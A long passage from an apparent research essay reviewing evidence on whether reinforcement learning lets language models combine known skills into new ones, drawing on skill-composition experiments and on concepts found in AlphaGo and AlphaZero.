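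Direct reinforcement learning did less well on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the base training increased its benefit considerably, but enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did not. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a related result from an experiment that controlled the base model's training data. Reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a limited share of fairly hard problems, with 7 to 10 operations. In that case, pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by more than 22 points. Reinforcement learning added little when pretraining had covered such problems thoroughly.

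This is better evidence of extension than most of the pass@k comparisons, because the test problems were longer than those in pretraining. It also suggests that results differ so much between experiments because a model that has learned too little rarely earns a reward, while one that has already mastered the material has little left to gain. The extension here consists of composing familiar operations into longer chains.

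### From small open models to frontier systems

All these models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the pass@k experiments by Yue et al. and Wen et al. had 32 billion. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed systems. They can measure how well a finished system performs, but not how often its base model would have produced the same solutions, because the companies don't give access to the base models.

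Results from small models show no clear trend with size to extrapolate. Nguyen and colleagues report that among models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger ones tended to lose more coverage. Wu and colleagues found that the 14B AceReason model lost only 0.9% of the questions its starting model had solved, while the 1.5B ProRL model lost 6.8%. Those two models also differ in training data and recipe, so neither result isolates the effect of size. The recipe clearly matters, since SELF and GRPO changed coverage in opposite directions from the same base model. Frontier developers may use methods that no one has tested publicly.

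Standard tests also can't show whether training extends what stronger models can solve. The starting model for the 14B AceReason solved all 30 AIME 2025 problems within 4,096 attempts at each, so training could not have raised that total. A useful test for a frontier system would need problems with checkable answers that the base model fails thousands of times and the trained system solves regularly. It would also take a lot of computation. Giving one model 8,192 attempts at each of the 1,547 mathematics problems in Wu and colleagues' study requires generating about 12.7 million answers.

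## Whether training can join known skills into new ones

Contest problems are a poor test of whether reinforcement learning adds skills, because nobody knows exactly which skills a model picked up from its pretraining text. Several groups have therefore invented tasks that the pretraining text is very unlikely to contain. They teach a model the separate skills without showing it how to combine them, then reward it for solving problems that require the combination.

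### Teaching the parts and holding back the whole

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 25 small functions that change a string of characters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another puts brackets around every letter. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16 and func_15, so that a model couldn't guess what they did from their names.

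Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already tuned Meta model, received the code of a single function and an input, and worked out the output. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts, and trained the model on these prompts and answers, so it had to memorise what each named function did.

In the second stage, the model received only the functions' names. In a typical problem, it had to compute func_15(func_16("tihess")) by applying func_16 first and func_15 to the result. The answer is «t»«i»«h»«e»«s». The model earned a reward only if its final string was right. The researchers trained it on combinations of one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others, so memorising particular pairs wouldn't help.

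Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Reinforcement learning on pairs gave 64% accuracy on held-out pairs. It also raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although training included no chains that long.

Yuan and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pair problems. It then scored only 15% on held-out pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. The gap between this method and reinforcement learning is surprisingly large, since both learn from the model's own successes. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely and draws fresh samples after each update, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

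The pass@k curves depended on the length of the chain. On single functions and pairs, the starting model caught up with the trained model when given more attempts, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found only sharpening partly because they used tasks that the base models already did well on with many attempts.

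### What the reward taught

A language model sorted the wrong answers to chains of three functions by type of error. Before reinforcement learning, more than half ignored the nesting and more than a third misread its structure. After training on pairs, none ignored the nesting, and most errors were in computing a single function.

This seems to be the removal of a bad habit more than a new idea. Llama had already been trained on a lot of computer code, where nested functions are common, and the first stage then trained it on about 116,000 answers that each used one function. The starting model could also solve most pairs if it had enough attempts, so there were successes to reward from the beginning. Still, training did extend what the model could do in practice to longer chains.

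Some of the test problems may also be easier than they look. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same kind of task but drops functions that duplicate others or leave most inputs unchanged. For example, a function that removes everything except letters does nothing to a string of letters, so a chain of three functions that includes it is effectively a chain of two. Such functions could inflate the scores on long chains, but they can't explain why reinforcement learning did so much better than imitation on the same test.

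Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the training transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one solution is 95 + 18 − 14. They taught a model the basic skills of Countdown by imitation, then applied reinforcement learning only to the string task. Training on combined string functions raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, compared with only 20% after training on single functions. A model with the string training but no Countdown skills failed completely. What the model learned about combining functions therefore helped on another task, but only when it already had the basic skills for that task.

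### When the whole task comes first

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of preparing a model for the same reinforcement learning. They created biographies of fictional people, linked by 39 kinds of relation such as spouse and business partner. In a typical question, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt gives the editor's name, and the model has to recall the other facts from its training.

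One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to answer some questions from memory and others from the prompt, but never on mixed questions, which require both. Another version was trained directly on mixed questions. The table gives the percentage of mixed questions each version answered correctly before reinforcement learning.

| Taught by imitation | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
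|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Mixed questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

Reinforcement learning on mixed questions nearly doubled the accuracy of the version that had learned the skills separately, and that version still clearly outperformed its starting model at 512 attempts per question. The version that had learned mixed questions directly gained almost nothing, and its starting model caught up within 32 attempts. The same algorithm can therefore appear either to make a model more reliable on questions it could already solve or to extend the range of questions it can solve, depending on what the model learned beforehand.

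Cheng and colleagues overstate the change when they say the trained model has a mechanism that is "functionally absent" from its starting model. The starting model already answered between a quarter and a third of the mixed questions on the first attempt, and even a question it failed 512 times could still have a success rate of up to 0.6%. The separate skills weren't elementary either. Each involved chains of two to five facts, so the model had already practised chaining and mainly had to learn to switch between the prompt and its memory.

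The change in the model's errors fits this description. On questions that it got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, the first mistake before training came on average 18.5% of the way through the reasoning and was usually a misreading of the prompt. After training, it came 71.8% of the way through and was usually an error in recalling a fact.

### Why known parts can be too little

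A similar experiment had the opposite result. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where counting past 10 returns to 0, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

They then chained these problems together. In one example, the first part is to find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1. The second is to find the number that gives 1 when the first answer is added to it, which is 0. If supervised training had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five parts. If it had included the kinds of problem only separately, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues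 acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers the explanation that knowing the parts doesn't help if the model never happens to produce a complete solution. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem needed a chain of two to four operations containing both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every intermediate string was right.

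Three small models received different amounts of preparation and then the same GRPO training. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed chains | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
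| F and G, then 300 mixed chains | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

After learning F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test chains in 64 attempts each. Two of them then learned nothing from reinforcement learning, but Gemma improved a great deal. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

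This explanation fits the other experiments reasonably well. The models in the string and biography studies already solved some combined problems, so they had successes to reinforce. The arithmetic experiment is less clear-cut because it has only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right 9% of the time. About half of all groups of eight guesses would contain a correct one, so a model that couldn't chain the parts would still earn rewards, mostly by luck. The studies also differ in model size and training settings, so the frequency of real successes probably doesn't fully explain their results.

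Another of Qu's results weakens the idea of separate "parts". Some models learned F alone and then 300 mixed chains, so their training included G only inside chains. Reinforcement learning raised their success rate from below 1% to between 17% and 40%, even though they had almost always failed at G by itself beforehand. A skill that looks like a separate part to a person may exist in a model only in certain contexts. Qu therefore concedes that measuring the parts has not yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions does not.

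Networks can learn to combine skills without reinforcement learning, after training on relatively few combinations. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports that small networks trained on 30 to 100 combinations of functions handled 3,125 unseen combinations almost perfectly, while networks trained only on single functions could not combine them. This casts some doubt on the claim by Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning is essential, although in both studies training on single functions was not enough.

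### Rewarding partial success

Developers can sometimes get a model past a success rate of zero without showing it a solution. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have been trained on solutions written in it. In one family of problems, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

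Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the starting model, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each, and training it using GRPO with a reward only for complete solutions brought no improvement. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. This soon stopped helping, with complete solutions still below 1% of attempts. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps. It then rose suddenly, and the trained model ended up solving the whole family of problems.

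This is stronger evidence of an added capability than the string experiment, because the language was new and the starting model had no observed successes. But on a harder family of problems, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Practice on related problems successfully replaced partial credit only when those problems also involved matching patterns. Practice on an equally difficult family, in which the tape stood for a number, did not help.

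### Stated and chosen combinations

The string problems tell the model exactly which functions to combine and in what order. Training on combined problems also works on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two existing problems so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the other. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 40.3% accuracy on chains of three problems after reinforcement learning on the original problems, and 69.4% when trained on the pairs instead. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 58.5% and 78.4%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

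Someone trying to solve an open problem has to work out what to combine. The number game Countdown is closer to that situation, since the player has to choose the operations and their order. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and produce solutions with tree shapes that had not appeared in training.

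Models learned balanced expressions like (a + b) × (c − d) before deeper, lopsided ones, and they stayed unreliable on expressions like a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right. So training can teach a model to choose combinations as well as carry them out, but success depends on the structure of the expression. Countdown supplies the numbers and the four operations, which leaves far fewer choices than a research problem does.

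### Asking for a different strategy

A change of strategy is closer to a new concept than a longer combination of known skills is. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics test based on Boden's three kinds of creativity, with 40 problem generators in areas such as algebra, geometry and combinatorics. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems, and compositional problems combine skills that the model practised separately. For instance, a model might train on finding common factors of whole numbers and on finding roots of polynomials, then be tested on finding the greatest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1.

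Transformative problems need a different approach from the one that worked in training. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Listing the cases and adding them up gives 130. The test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from three different letters, with n − 1 copies of each. The number of cases grows with n, so it is easier to count all the words that unlimited copies would allow and subtract the impossible ones. Unlimited copies would allow 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

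Reinforcement learning clearly improved Qwen models on exploratory problems. It helped much less on compositional problems and little or not at all on transformative ones.

These results are discouraging for anyone who expects reward to produce new strategies, but they test that expectation only indirectly. The missing strategy, counting everything and subtracting the exceptions, is a standard technique, so it was new relative to the training problems but not to human text. Training also never rewarded it, because listing cases worked on every training problem. The results show that models don't readily switch to a strategy they have probably read about, but not what they would do if training rewarded the switch.

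*RL Grokking Recipe* applies the same three-way division to programming. In its bouncing-ball task, the model writes a program that simulates a ball inside a polygon and reports the ball's position at a given time. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six families of this task, including ones with rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. They then tested it on combinations it had not seen in training, such as a container that both rotates and moves. The model solved 60% to 70% of these, up from almost none before training.

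This is a much better result on combinations than *OMEGA* reports. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a model can often join two working pieces of code, while the mathematics problems require it to work out how two methods fit together. If they are right, success at combining code may not predict success at combining ideas in a proof.

The success rate stayed near zero on the transformative problems, which used special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly, for example by bouncing straight up and down. Sun and colleagues think such cases require the model to discover new invariants, or quantities that stay constant during the motion. But a fully correct simulator should handle a ball that moves vertically without any special insight. The failures may therefore come from programs that work for typical paths and break on unusual ones, which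 would make them weaker evidence about new ideas.

*Select and Improve* includes a more direct test, because the model is rewarded on problems that need the missing strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught models to solve arithmetic problems by applying the steps in order, by working backwards from the result, or both. Working backwards is the natural way to recover an unknown starting number. On long problems of that kind, models taught only the forward method were right 10.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, barely above chance, and 11.0% after. Models taught both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7% on a mix of problems suited to each method, mainly because they learned when to use each one.

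Reward was very effective for choosing between strategies but didn't help the model find the missing one, even though undoing steps in reverse is a simple idea that almost certainly appeared in its pretraining data. The result comes from one small model trained on about a thousand problems, so it doesn't show what a larger system would do. It does suggest that a strategy can be present in human text and still be too hard in practice for a model to find after later training has pushed it towards another.

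### When a combination becomes a concept

Combining known skills could produce a new concept, since many human concepts consist of older ones. A prime number, for example, is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself, so anyone who understands division already has all the parts. The idea helps with many problems and a child can learn it in a few minutes, so it easily meets Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept.

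Most combinations don't meet it. The 25 string functions can form almost 10 million chains of five, and hardly any of those would help with anything else. So producing more combinations isn't enough to produce concepts. A learner also has to notice that a particular combination is useful on many problems, store it as a unit, and reuse it. This makes later searches much shorter, as with the bundles of moves described earlier.

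Yuan and colleagues base their account on the psychologist John Anderson's 1982 theory that people acquire new skills by composing old ones and then internalising the result. Their experiment gives good evidence of composing but much less of internalising, because a model that works out func_16 and then func_15 from scratch every time gets the same answer as one that has stored the pair. A better test would be to train a model on problems in which one pair keeps recurring, then check whether it makes fewer mistakes on that pair inside a longer chain than on equally difficult pairs it has practised less. To meet the definition fully, the stored pair would also have to help another learner.

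The best candidate for a stored unit in these experiments is the general ability to use one result as the input to the next step, since it carried over from strings to Countdown. It is useful on many problems, and a model can learn it from a few hundred examples, so it is arguably a concept. But it isn't a new one, since introductory programming books explain it. The Manufactoria solutions are new to the model in a stronger sense, but their logic resembles finite-state machines, which computer scientists have studied for decades.

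If a model combined known skills in a way that helped on many problems and that nobody had written down, it would have a concept absent from human text. This narrows the disagreement between people who expect recombination to be enough and people who expect new concepts, because a sufficiently useful recombination would satisfy both. These experiments don't test how a model would find such a combination, because the researchers chose the functions, decided which combinations to reward and, in most cases, told the model what to combine.

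## What Go and chess programs learned that humans had not

A program that learns a board game by playing has to find useful combinations of skills itself. People have recorded and studied Go and chess for centuries, so experts can often tell whether an idea in a program's play was already known. Of the two programs discussed most in this debate, AlphaGo began with human games, much as a language model begins with human text, whereas AlphaZero began with only the rules.

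### A move that people would rarely play

Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, then had it improve by playing against versions of itself. The program searched through possible continuations using two neural networks, a policy network that picked promising moves and a value network that predicted who would win from a given position.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 moves sampled from a faithful imitation of human play in that position would include move 37 at least once with probability 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. The probability would be 56% with 8,192 samples, the number Wu and colleagues allowed on some mathematics problems. By the standards of the pass@k experiments,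 the move was near the limit of what sampling from human play would find, but not clearly beyond it.

Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, disagrees. In a passage on Google Arts & Culture, he says that no experienced player would ever have made the move. This is hard to settle because the estimate comes from AlphaGo's own calculations, and nobody can check a probability of 1 in 10,000 against a position that arose once. But Lee Sedol played a move with the same estimated probability, his 78th in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

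About 325 points on the board were empty when AlphaGo made move 37. A player choosing among them at random would pick that point one time in 325, roughly 30 times as often as a human is estimated to. Any program could therefore have listed the move as a candidate, but recognising that it was good was difficult. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have scored very highly in AlphaGo's search to outweigh its low probability as a human choice. AlphaGo improved on its human examples mainly by judging better where a move would lead.

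Sampling alone doesn't provide that judgement. If a language model wrote a brilliant idea once in 10,000 answers, a checker could pick it out if it led to a correct final answer, but not if the attempt later failed.

AlphaGo learned from human games first, so we can't tell how much of its judgement came from them. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, entirely by having it play Go against itself, and trained AlphaZero the same way on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's chess network has since become the main source of evidence about what such a program learns.

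### Human concepts without human games

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether AlphaZero's network had formed the concepts that human players use. The network processes a chess position through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. It then outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result.

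To look for a concept, the researchers trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. One concept was whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. The researchers labelled up to 100,000 positions from human games with the correct answer, fitted the probe's weights to them, and tested it on other positions. They left AlphaZero's network unchanged, so an accurate probe meant that the layer already held the information in an easily extracted form. They tested 116 concepts they had programmed themselves and the components of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess engine.

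The probes predicted many of these concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. They did much worse on a network with random weights or on the raw position, so training must have made the information easier to extract. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's predictions of the game's result. After about 128,000 steps, the pieces' values relative to a pawn had approached those in ordinary chess books.

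Many human chess concepts therefore seem to reflect the game itself, since a program that had never seen a human game learned something close to them. This is evidence against the idea that a program trained only on reward would use entirely alien chess concepts, so a program whose play looks strange may still rely heavily on familiar ideas.

But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. For example, probes could predict Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers, but that measure contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluation. Some matches with human concepts also weakened as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's measure of threats, for instance, became easier to predict from the activations and then harder again. When McGrath and colleagues automatically split the activations into recurring patterns, they couldn't explain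 most of the patterns in the later layers. The unexplained patterns could include new concepts, but they could also be familiar concepts in an unfamiliar form or steps in choosing a move.

AlphaZero's opening play also developed differently from that of humans. It started by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and gradually narrowed its choice, whereas recorded human play began with an overwhelming preference for advancing the king's pawn two squares and became more varied over the centuries. But repeated training runs sometimes produced different preferences. In one well-known opening, two of four runs gave a particular reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. Many experts consider that reply and its main alternative equally good. So when AlphaZero plays differently from people, it may have settled on one of several good options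 by chance.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

A probe can find only concepts that a researcher has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from AlphaZero's choices instead. The paper is the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study that defined a concept as a useful, minimal and teachable unit of knowledge.

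The researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, 75 rating points apart. From AlphaZero's games, they selected positions where the two versions preferred different moves, because those positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late.

AlphaZero's search compares many possible lines of play from each position. The researchers took the line that it preferred and several that it rated clearly worse. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that this concept corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. To find the direction, they looked for a list of weights v that solved this problem:

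minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same list for a worse line. Multiplying the activations by the weights and summing the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimising it sets most of the weights to zero, which fits the requirement that a concept be minimal. If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

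Suppose a network had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the worse one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would give the preferred line a score of 5 and the worse line 3, so they would satisfy the condition and count as a candidate concept.

Finding candidates is easy. One position gives perhaps a few dozen inequalities, while the layer Schut and colleagues studied most has 16,384 activations, so some list of weights will nearly always fit. They acknowledge that many candidates are familiar concepts or apply to only one position, and they used two filters to remove these.

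### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, the researchers searched for other positions, called prototypes, in which the same weights gave AlphaZero's preferred line the higher score. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that agreed with the final version's best move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

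This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts shown in the published results, students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The random positions are an important control because any lesson from a much stronger player should help somewhat. The experiment is good evidence that the prototypes share something useful, though it doesn't identify what.

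The student in those results had completed only 16,000 training iterations. In McGrath and colleagues' study, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik judged that AlphaZero at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth. If the two counts are comparable, the student was a weak player, and some of what it learned may have been familiar to any grandmaster. The first filter shows that a concept is teachable, but a separate test is needed to show that it is new to people.

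Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations in each layer. Each position's activations in a layer form a list of numbers, and the rank is the number of independent directions among those lists. If every list is a mixture of the same two lists, the rank is at most 2, however many lists there are.

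In layer 19, the last before the network splits into separate parts for choosing moves and predicting results, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. In a later layer that helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank than those from the human games (728 against 730), so greater variety on the board doesn't seem to explain the difference.

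The second filter applied the same idea to individual concepts. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main directions in the human games, then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

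Rank is a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and Schut and colleagues call it informal. A direction that makes a tiny difference in a few positions adds as much to the rank as one that matters in every game. A new concept might also combine directions already found in human games, which would leave the rank unchanged. AlphaZero's network trained on its own games, so it may draw finer distinctions among positions like those than among human ones, even if no single new idea accounts for the difference.

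The comparison also uses grandmasters' games rather than their writing or knowledge. Grandmasters may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to play it, or avoid it because it is risky for a person with limited time. The second filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, which is a weaker claim than that the concept is absent from human text.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

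The researchers then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters: Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four are current or former world champions, according to the published paper. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

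| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives 44% for the last figure, which corresponds to 7 correct answers out of 16. Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

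These numbers are encouraging but small. If the teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten would be rises about 5% of the time. The published paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much that average might vary by chance) of 0.12. But the spread of gains across concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the paper's figure suggests. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

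A larger sample would not settle what the grandmasters learned. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might realise that the obvious move is usually wrong, start looking for quiet or surprising ones, and score higher without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with grandmasters, who look for unusual ideas all the time.

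The human experiment had no control like the random positions used with the student networks. The researchers could have taught some grandmasters one set of concepts and tested them on another. If those grandmasters improved as much on the concepts they had not studied, general practice would explain the gain. The puzzles before and after the teaching could also have differed in difficulty, although the researchers assigned them at random.

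Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure, because a grandmaster could understand a position and still get no credit for choosing a different move. In one position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that this was the worst of the drawing moves in practice, since the others gave the opponent chances to go wrong. In another position, several moves were about equally good.

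### In what sense the concepts are new

The clearest example is a puzzle in which AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight. Black pushes a pawn to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one later continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

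Experienced players know each part of this plan. They often provoke pawn moves that weaken a king's position, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen. The experts were surprised by the connection between a small provocation and a sacrifice that helped only in the long run. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues say the concepts they found often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against the principles human players learn, such as developing their pieces, controlling the centre, protecting the king and avoiding giving up material. AlphaZero seems to give less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

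A different weighting can change a decision without adding a concept. Suppose two players judge moves by material plus w times space. The first move wins a pawn but loses one unit of space, and the second gives up a pawn but gains one unit of space. A player who sets w at 0.5 scores the first move +0.5 and the second −0.5. A player who sets w at 1.5 reverses those scores. They use the same two concepts but disagree about how much space is worth. If one of them had found a general rule for when space is worth more than a pawn, however, that rule could itself be a concept, since it would apply to many positions and a student could learn it.

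Schut and colleagues use the phrase "superhuman knowledge" for both new reasoning over existing knowledge and knowledge that people lack, and their study can't easily separate the two. They also say that it may be unclear exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common. This is a problem for the claim that each concept is a single unit, because a list of weights might pick out loosely related good plans that no single idea explains.

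AlphaZero's ideas may be new even if they all sound like recombinations of familiar ones. Any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because the words already have meanings. I think AlphaZero probably found some useful combinations of familiar ideas that strong players had not recognised as units. These combinations would be new in the sense that matters for search, since they would help a player find plans that the usual principles rule out. The evidence for ideas that can't be built from familiar ones is much weaker.

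AlphaZero also probably did not need these concepts to surpass human players. The method compared two late versions of the program that were only 75 rating points apart. AlphaZero's lead over the best human players was far larger than that, so the weaker version was almost certainly superhuman too. Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion using concepts that people supplied. The new concepts may therefore help explain how an already superhuman program became stronger.

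A more direct test would be to remove a concept from AlphaZero and measure how much worse it plays. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a related experiment with known strategic themes. Nudging the network's activations towards a theme's direction helped it solve puzzles on that theme, which suggests such directions can affect its choices. Researchers could find out whether any of the new concepts were necessary for superhuman chess by suppressing all of them and testing whether the program still beat every human.

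### What carries over to language models

AlphaGo started from human examples and still found moves that experts would reject. In that respect, it is a better precedent for language models than AlphaZero. But both programs had advantages that a language model lacks.

First, as Yue and colleagues pointed out, a player of Go or chess has a small set of choices. A chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves, so AlphaZero could start by playing almost at random and still produce games with a winner. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^100 different passages of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense.

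Self-play also keeps the difficulty at a suitable level. When AlphaZero plays a copy of itself, both sides are equally strong, so its games include wins and losses at every stage of training, though draws become more common as it improves. An unsolved mathematics problem doesn't become easier to suit the learner, so a developer has to adjust the difficulty.

The amount of training differs too. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 4 billion positions counting repeats. Many human concepts became easy to detect only after 32,000 steps. Several of the language-model experiments described earlier stopped after 300 to 500 steps. The steps aren't directly comparable, and language models don't have to learn the basic concepts from scratch. Still, if the most advanced ideas come last, as they seemed to in AlphaZero, a short run is unlikely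 to produce them.

A language model starts with concepts from many fields, whereas AlphaZero's chess network had only chess. The language model might therefore get further than a game program by recombining what people already know, and might need fewer new concepts to reach the same level of performance.

### Language models trained on chess

Training language models on chess removes some of these differences, since the game and its rules stay the same, but the results so far are modest. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to choose chess moves. They compared a right-or-wrong reward with a more detailed one, in which a network already trained on chess scored every move. The detailed reward often worked better, but all the models stopped improving far below expert level.

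The models failed even though the scoring network gave them useful feedback when they didn't find the best move, so a shortage of reward can't be the whole explanation. Hwang and colleagues found evidence that the models had learned too little about chess during pretraining, and they suggest that reinforcement learning alone may not be able to make up for it. AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and self-play, so the difficulty must lie in this combination of model, training method and amount of practice, not in reinforcement learning as such.

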